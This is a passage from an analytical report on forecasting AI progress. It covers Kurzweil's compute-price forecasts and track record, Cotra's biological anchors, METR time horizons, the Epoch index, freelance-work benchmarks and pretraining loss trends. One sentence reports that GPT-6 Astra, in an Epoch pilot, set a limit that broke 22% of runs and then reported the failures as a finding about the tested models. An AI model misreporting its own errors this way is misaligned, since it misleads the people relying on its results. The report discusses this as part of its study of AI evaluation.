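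Adjusting for inflation would almost halve the gaps, because Kurzweil's dollars were worth nearly twice as much as those of 2025. Other adjustments would widen them. Epoch AI uses the highest speed on each chip's specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach, and its prices leave out the rest of the computer. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that purchase prices also leave out electricity and cooling.

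Kurzweil's own recent figure confirms the shortfall. In an interview printed in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he said that Nvidia's latest chip did half a trillion calculations per second for a dollar. At that rate, $1,000 buys 500 trillion calculations per second, a fortieth of his estimate for the brain, two years after the forecast date. Even this figure looks high, since Epoch AI's data imply about 270 billion per dollar for Nvidia's GB200, a leading chip at the time, at only 4-bit precision.

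The essay makes an allowance for neural networks, but it does not rescue the forecast. Kurzweil said that his figures after 2000 counted the simple calculations a neural network needs, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. With that allowance, an ordinary processor would have needed only 200 trillion calculations per second for $1,000, which is not far above the 70 trillion available in 2023. But AI chips are designed for these simple calculations, so their speeds already include most of the saving, and applying the allowance to them would count it twice.

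### How fast computing is getting cheaper

Growth of 49% a year means doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's 90% range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. The range is wide because the series has only 12 quarters. The pace was also very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Someone who measured the trend in mid-2024 would have thought growth had nearly stopped.

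A longer comparison gives almost the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so computing power per dollar rose 37-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. In an older analysis, Epoch AI found that it doubled more slowly, every 2.5 years for graphics processors in general and every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning.

All these rates are slower than the 16 months in Kurzweil's 2024 book, let alone the pace of his 2001 formula.

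### How much an error in the brain estimate matters

Each number in the brain estimate could be wrong. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, close enough to the assumed number that the result barely changes. Neuroscientists often assume several thousand connections per neuron instead of 1,000. Most neurons fire far less than 200 times a second on average, so the actual number of signals is perhaps a hundred times lower. But if a useful copy of the brain had to reproduce the chemistry inside each connection, simulating one signal could take thousands of calculations. Joe Carlsmith of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy reviewed the question in 2020 and considered figures from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations per second plausible.

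Kurzweil argued that such errors hardly matter, since an estimate that is wrong by orders of magnitude shifts the date by "a relatively small number of years". Whether he is right depends on the doubling time:

shift in years = doubling time × log₂(error factor)

| Doubling time | 10-fold error | 1,000-fold error | 10,000-fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1.7 years | 6 years | 17 years | 23 years |
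| 2.5 years | 8 years | 25 years | 33 years |

On Kurzweil's accelerating curve, a thousandfold error in the estimate of computing needed shifts the date by less than nine years, so his claim was reasonable if the curve was right. At the rates Epoch AI has measured, the same error shifts the date by 17 to 25 years. At those rates, Carlsmith's range alone covers more than two decades, too wide to distinguish a forecast of 2029 from one of 2050.

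### Enough hardware without the intelligence

The $1,000 limit is arbitrary. It roughly marks when ordinary people could afford the hardware, but a government or a large company can spend far more. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. IBM's Sequoia reached 2 × 10^16 calculations per second at 64-bit precision in 2012, so this forecast was only about two years early. At the end of 2025, chips with the same speed at 8-bit precision cost about $114,000.

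Machines with the brain's estimated computing power have therefore existed since 2012. Nobody had the software to make Sequoia think like a person, so when the hardware arrives can be a poor guide to when human-level AI will.

The brain estimate also covers only the computing needed to run a mind. Today's AI systems first have to be trained on a huge number of examples, and training the largest takes thousands of chips for months.

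### What the hardware curve leaves out

The amount of computing used in training depends on the budget as well as the price of chips. Developers also keep finding algorithms that achieve the same result with less computing. Forecasters combine these factors into effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander from February 2026, reports estimates based on Epoch AI's data. The computing used for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year. If chips account for 49% growth a year, the growth divides up as follows:

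| Source of growth | Yearly multiple | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.5 | 17% |
| Bigger budgets and longer training runs | 2.4 | 37% |
| Better algorithms | 3.0 | 46% |
| All together | about 10.7 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms, because the multiples multiply one another. Kurzweil's curve covers only the first row, about a sixth of the total.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of using AI to reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Cheaper chips can explain only about a sixth to a quarter of the fall. Better algorithms probably explain much of the rest, but competition between sellers also lowers prices.

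Training data have grown at another rate. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion. That is a 50-fold rise, or 2.7-fold a year. Developers can't sustain this growth with human-written text because the supply is limited.

These trends can also end at different times. It is easier for a company to raise its AI budget tenfold from $10 million than from $100 billion. If budgets stopped growing while the other trends continued, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, even though the price of computing would keep falling at the same rate.

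### Biological anchors

The most detailed attempt to include these other factors was a 2020 report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when it would become affordable to train transformative AI. Her method had three steps:

1. She estimated how much computing the training would take, using several comparisons with biology.
2. She projected how much effective compute a developer could afford each year, from the price of computing, willingness to spend and the efficiency of algorithms.
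3. She calculated the chance that the affordable amount would exceed the required amount by a given year.

The comparisons, or anchors, gave very different answers. For some, Cotra started from the brain's computing power and estimated how much training a network of that size would need if its tasks lasted seconds, weeks or years. The most extreme anchor was the computation done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them, which gave a median date in the early 2050s.

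In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. By early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, most forecasts in the debate lay between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra's original date no longer seemed plausible.

The main problem turned out to be the forecasts of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Over ten years, the expected rate gives a 14-fold gain and the actual rate a 59,000-fold gain. Their assumptions about spending and the price of computing were fairly close to what happened. The strange anchors also mattered less. Alexander notes that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting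 hours to days.

Cotra based her figure mainly on a study of image recognition. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not test their improvements on it directly. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so it was a poor guide to progress on the hardest problems. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

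Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, the two models projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. If training required a trillion times as much effective compute as in 2020, it would reach that level in about 2042 at the slower rate and about 2032 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because growth in spending slows down in her model.

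Critics at the time concentrated on hardware. Dan Luu, a software engineer, complained in 2022 that the future price of computing largely determined the result and that Cotra had no firm basis for her estimate of it. By Luu's account, the model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computing stopped getting cheaper and 88% if it became free. Luu was right to question how confident anyone could be in the model, but the large error was in the figure for algorithms. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed that this figure was also poorly supported, though he treated this as a side issue.

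When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave a date of 2030. That shows how much the growth rates mattered, but it is weak evidence that human-level AI will arrive then. Crox already knew how fast AI had progressed, and the result still depends on the guess about how much computing is enough. It also depends on spending continuing to grow, and algorithms continuing to improve, at their recent pace.

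### How Kurzweil defends 2029

In April 2026, Kurzweil stood by his date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), telling a conference in San Francisco that it would certainly arrive by 2029, although its definition could be vague (이, 2026, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*).

Kurzweil's definition of human-level AI has become more demanding. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) described his forecast as being of an AI that could pass as human. He had bet $20,000 on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In the 2025 interview, he defined AGI as a system that can do what an expert in any field can do, in all fields at once. He called this "actually the same prediction" as passing the Turing test. Yet a machine could hold a convincing conversation without being able to design a bridge, and Kurzweil said an AGI would have to hide some of its abilities to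 pass for human. He expects people to argue for about five years over whether machines have passed the test, and nearly everyone to agree by 2029 that they have.

Kurzweil's argument has also changed. He used to expect engineers to get the software by copying the brain's design. In the 2025 interview, he started from his chart of computing since 1939, which now shows a 75-quadrillion-fold improvement. He added that better software can multiply that improvement by millions. In remarks collected on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that in 1999 he used the price-performance data to predict human-level AI by 2029.

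He is right that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, would have been impossible without cheap computing. But the chart alone can't give a date for human-level AI, because it doesn't show how much computing a machine needs to be intelligent. An estimate of the brain's computing power once supplied that figure, and $1,000 is unlikely to buy that much computing before the mid-2030s. Dropping the $1,000 limit and including software gains gives a more realistic account of progress, but it requires a new estimate of how much hardware and software together are enough.

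### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil also defends the date with his record. When TWiT's presenter asked about his success rate, he said that 86% of his 147 predictions from 1999 about 2009 were correct within a year. Other people have reached very different figures:

| Scored by | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
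| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | the same set | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59, for various dates | 7% |

In the first count, Kurzweil rated 89 of the 108 predictions "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", the latter meaning that they would come true within a few years. IEEE Spectrum objected to how he interpreted the predictions. He had written that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and counted this as correct because some manufacturers stacked their chips. A market survey had projected that even by 2015 such chips would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest. He also counted his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses as correct, arguing that he had never said they would be common.

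The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked other people to judge Kurzweil's predictions. In the first round, described in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), nine volunteers used a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% of the predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. The second group, recruited through a volunteering website, gave harsher ratings.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers, using Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

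Luu objects that these percentages count ratings instead of predictions, and that volunteers could skip any prediction. Skipping can't have mattered much for 2019, because 24 of the 34 volunteers rated all 105 predictions and supplied over 80% of the ratings. The choice of what to count matters more, because only 3 of the 105 predictions come out as "true" if one averages the ratings for each and rounds to the nearest category.

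Luu scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia that admirers had cited as proof of the 86%. Luu read each prediction strictly, left out those too vague to judge, and failed a prediction with several parts if any part was wrong. Four of the remaining 59 passed, or 7 of 62 on a slightly more generous count. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that imitate natural selection) would both be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong, although neural networks were by then the main method in AI.

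Even the number of predictions depends on the scorer. Kurzweil counted 108 for 2009 and later 147, while Armstrong split the text into 172. Splitting a prediction can also change its score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so the forecast got half marks even though the new technology it predicted was not in use.

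Luu's strict score measures how often the world matched Kurzweil's exact words, while Kurzweil's more generous score measures how often he could point to something that resembled them. The volunteers' scores are the most useful, because the volunteers had no stake in the result and could give partial credit. But nobody asked other forecasters to make predictions on the same questions in 1999, so we can't tell from the percentages how much better or worse he did than his contemporaries.

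### Did the hardware forecasts do better?

If the law of accelerating returns is a good forecasting tool, it should work best for computing hardware. The scorings don't show whether it does. Luu refused to grade most of the forecasts about calculations per second because the type of calculation was undefined, and none of the scorers compared results by subject.

Kurzweil's individual forecasts have a mixed record. He predicted that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009, which Luu accepts was technically true at peak speed. For 2019, he predicted that $4,000 in 1999 dollars, or about $7,800 in 2025 dollars, would buy the computing power of a human brain. By Epoch AI's figures, that sum still bought less than a thirtieth of that computing power in early 2023, even at 8-bit precision. His curve fit well for ten years and then rose too fast, as one would expect if growth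 did not accelerate.

His predictions about the devices themselves were less accurate. He expected that by 2019 carbon nanotubes would have replaced ordinary chips and hard disks would have disappeared, but neither happened.

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts about software were more accurate. He was right that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000. A reader who commented on Armstrong's results in 2020 thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, but had foreseen speech recognition, machine translation and the spread of neural networks better than he could have by extrapolating past trends. Several of these arrived closer to 2019 than to 2009, the date he had given for some of them.

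Forecasts about how people would live did badly. All the volunteers who rated them agreed that five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, about realistic virtual presence and artificial touch, were false. He had also expected computer-simulated teachers to do most of the teaching. Such changes depend on people wanting the product, which cheap computing doesn't guarantee.

Kurzweil's health forecasts have failed most clearly. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. In 2016 he expected this to happen around 2029. In April 2026, according to 이, he gave 2032, which is 21 years later than the date he gave 25 years earlier. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of him, adds that he said in 2009 that technology would restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

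### How a date can be right when its derivation is weak

Human-level AI could still arrive around 2029. Few experts took that date seriously when Kurzweil chose it. He recalls a conference at Stanford in 2000 where most participants agreed that machines would reach human level but thought it would take about a hundred years. The capabilities of AI systems in 2026 fit his forecast much better than theirs.

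If Kurzweil turns out to be right about 2029, it will be partly because his errors offset one another. He overestimated how much computing $1,000 would buy, but developers made up for this by spending billions of dollars. At late-2025 prices, $10 billion of chips running at 8-bit precision provides about 90,000 times the computing power he estimated for the brain. He expected the software to come from scanning brains, which remains far out of reach, but researchers trained neural networks on text and other data. A forecaster in 2001 who followed Kurzweil's argument but knew how slowly computing would get cheaper and brain scanning would improve would have chosen a date well after 2029.

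Cotra's method better described how AI would progress than Kurzweil's did, because it included spending, algorithms and the cost of training, but one poor estimate made her date many years later. The accuracy of a single date is therefore weak evidence for or against the method behind it.

The intermediate steps are a better test because each involves a separate prediction that can be checked. Kurzweil's argument implied a certain price for computing in 2023 and detailed scans of the working brain in the 2020s, and both predictions failed. His broader expectation, that much more computing would lead to much more capable AI, has held up well. It supports forecasts that AI will keep improving as developers use more computing, but we can't use it to determine whether human-level AI is three years away or fifteen.

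## Extending AI progress from measured tasks to other work

Forecasters can now test AI systems, plot the results over time and extend the line, so they no longer have to rely on the price of computing and an estimate of how much computing would match a brain. But the tests cover only some kinds of work, mostly tasks that a computer can mark. Biotechnology gives reason for caution about extending the trend to other work, since developing a drug became more expensive even as reading DNA became vastly cheaper.

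### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The system itself usually works several times faster than a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
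2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the system's success rate to the human time.

The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Ordinary benchmarks are of little use for measuring long trends because AI systems soon score close to 100%, and researchers then have to write a harder test with a new scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem by measuring three sets of tasks on one scale, based on how long they take people. The tasks range from steps that take a second to research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

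METR's first paper on the subject, in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

### How fast the horizon has grown since

Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several well-known models:

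| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled every 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Under the seven-month doubling trend, it would have grown from 50 minutes in February 2025 to only 2.7 hours a year later.

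The last figure in the table, for Opus 4.6, is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Even 5 hours is well above the old trend, so growth has almost certainly sped up, but nobody can tell by how much. Measured from o1, the doubling time is 4.8 months if the true figure is 5 hours and 2.1 months if it is 66.

The range is so wide because the test has too few hard tasks. METR (2026) added more tasks in January, but the newest models still failed relatively few. In May, METR estimated a time horizon of about 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This made it harder for forecasters to tell whether the trend was accelerating.

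### The comparison across domains

"How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?" (METR, 2025) examined whether the growth in AI time horizons was peculiar to software, using existing benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving. Time horizons grew exponentially in the other fields too, mostly at similar rates, but their levels differed greatly. When AI systems had to operate a computer through its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. The time horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system grew more slowly than the rest, doubling about every 20 months.

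If two fields grow at the same rate, the one that is behind reaches each level a fixed time after the other. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, which is a delay of a little over two years at four months per doubling and nearly four years at seven months. So someone who knows that a new field will progress as fast as software can still be wrong by years about when it will reach a given level.

The comparison gives some support for extending the trend, but it could include only fields that already had a benchmark. It therefore leaves out work that is hard to score, such as managing people or choosing a research topic. Farmer and Lafond's cost data probably missed many failed products for a similar reason.

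### What critics say about the graph

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial and its human sample too small and biased. Software scores every task, no other people or AI systems are involved, and mistakes seldom have consequences. METR acknowledges these differences from real work, and found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

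Errors in the human completion times affect the trend in time horizons less than their level. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every time horizon would be double its correct value, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the bias differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because fewer people finish the long ones.

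Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. METR replies that the horizon for 80% success has grown at a very similar rate, and it expects the same at higher success rates. But the 80% horizon is much shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview it is about 4 hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon, which makes b equal to 1 in the formula. On that curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of 1.8 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks to measure one.

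The most serious challenge comes from records of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI. After an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's trend gives task lengths 41 and 33 times longer. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

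Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to the problem, who may need up to ten times as long as a specialist who knows the project. That leaves a factor of three or four for messier work and other differences. The slower growth is harder to explain, since it means the gap is more than a fixed delay. However, staff choose which tasks to give an AI system, and if they hand over harder ones as it improves, its measured success will rise more slowly than its ability. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are less like real work.

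### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines dozens of benchmarks, so it is less dependent on any one set of tasks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows another S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates these values together from every result it has. This lets it compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

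Epoch AI's capability scale has no natural unit. It was fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 174 doesn't mean a model is 16% more capable than GPT-5. Scores also change as new results come in. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Jaeho Lee) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 points, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists it at 166.

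According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the rate METR has measured. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule was fitted to the models METR had tested.

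Forecasters now apply the rule beyond the range of METR's tasks. Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd started from Anthropic's internal version of the index. The estimate extends a relationship found on shorter tasks, so it can't confirm that the relationship holds for longer ones.

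A single number also doesn't show how a model's performance differs between fields. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, it scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the usual rate.

### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including research plans, data analysis and graphic design. People grade the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that in the first round, in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not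 return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

The second round compared newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor had in October, despite a higher index score.

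The first round had only 11 tasks, so one or two unusual results could explain much of such a gap. Task selection also makes progress look slower than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

A larger test shows that AI can also improve quickly at work graded by humans. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 freelance projects that took people an average of 29 hours. Human evaluators decide whether the AI system's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports that the best model's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety describes this as doubling every three months, which can't continue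 because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, have no such ceiling. They rose 27-fold in 13 months. If they kept rising at that pace, the success rate would be about 76% in May 2027 and 94% in November 2027. But the recent rise depends heavily on one model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%. The next-best model scored 21.3%.

Human graders are still necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an attempt to replace them with AI judges, which gave GPT-5.5 a success rate almost three times as high as human graders did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its actual 3D model had flaws that a judge could notice only by opening the model.

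### Trends that suddenly speed up

Progress can also be much faster than a trend suggests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like environments whose rules a player must work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November.

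Those two figures overstate the change somewhat. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and it scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Even so, nobody could have predicted a rise to 70% in eight months by extrapolating from earlier scores near zero. A model can improve without raising its percentage score until it begins to solve whole tasks, and then the score can rise very fast.

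An earlier acceleration came with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found that progress became two to three times faster on three measures around that time, but did not change on a fourth. The fourth measure gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their training on such conditions, which may be why progress there didn't speed up. Progress can therefore accelerate on several tests without accelerating on other kinds of work, even within programming.

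### The break in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models on part of its own code. A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model. That gain seems modest given the difference between an early chatbot and a system that solves famous open problems, so the loss alone gives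 little idea of what a model can do.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.69. A fall from 0.76 to that level would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

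The old rate may be a poor baseline, because most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the loss then hardly changed for almost three years. On LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line partly shows OpenAI catching up, and the average since GPT-3.5, roughly 0.06 a year, may be a better guide to the long run. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research.

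Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the bend might be an artefact of the measurement. Zvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

Evidence from Anthropic more strongly suggests that AI is a cause of the acceleration. In November 2026 METR reported that the company's models had gained points on its internal index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which had seen internal data and interviewed staff, ruled out faster growth in training compute and thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's complaint that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano,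 who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

### Kaplan's objections to loss as a yardstick

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on loss would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

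Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference is about 19 months of progress, none of which would appear on a chart of loss. Pachocki accepts that loss leaves out gains from reasoning. He adds that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so even steady improvement in ability would eventually look like a slowdown.

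### Will the advance in mathematics spread?

Two essays from November 2026 draw different conclusions from the same uneven progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, and he changed his mind largely because of how fast AI advanced in mathematics.

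Pachocki argues in more detail that this progress could extend to AI research. His company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year when a better model suddenly began to solve one after another. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. He therefore thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

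AI research is easier to judge than a business plan but harder to check than a formal proof. Anyone can compare a new training method's loss with the old method's. But a computer can check a proof quickly, while outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. Small experiments are faster, though their results don't always hold at full scale. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and in Epoch AI's tests the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

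The success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI will speed up the parts of AI research that give quick, numerical results. It is much weaker evidence that AI will speed up every field by 2030, because most fields have nothing like a proof checker. The freelance results show that the best models' success rate on open-ended work has also risen very fast, though they are still much less reliable at it.

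### What the current forecasts extrapolate

Current forecasts differ in both their dates and the trends they extend. Todd extended Anthropic's internal data on the share of its research that AI does. METR's Thomas Kwa built a simple eight-parameter model of how AI will automate its own development. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in April and May 2026.

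| Forecaster | Basis | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI's share of research at Anthropic | Nearly full automation of that research | End of 2027 |
| Patel | Recent advances, especially in mathematics | AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 |
| Kwa | Model of AI development | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 |
| Erdil | Personal judgement | Full automation | 2040 |
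| Superforecasters | Personal judgement | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047 |
| Experts | Personal judgement | The same | 2050 |

The last two dates are medians that assume the milestone arrives this century. "Top" means better than 90% of the profession. *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* (Faster, Please!) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human help.

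The forecasts differ partly because their milestones differ. AI research consists largely of programming and experiments, where AI is strong, whereas the panel's milestone requires success in every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the slowest one. METR expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. But even a thousandfold difference is only ten doublings, which would take three to six years at the rates METR has measured, so it can't account for a gap of two decades. Anyone who accepts both Todd's date and the panel's must expect progress in some occupations to be much slower than in software, or to depend on something other than task length.

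The panel also answered before most of the advances of summer and autumn 2026. Todd's forecast has the opposite weakness, because it extends a short, fast-moving series from a single company, Anthropic. Farmer and Lafond's formula would give a forecast from such a series a wide error band, and even that band would not account for the difference between research at Anthropic and work elsewhere.

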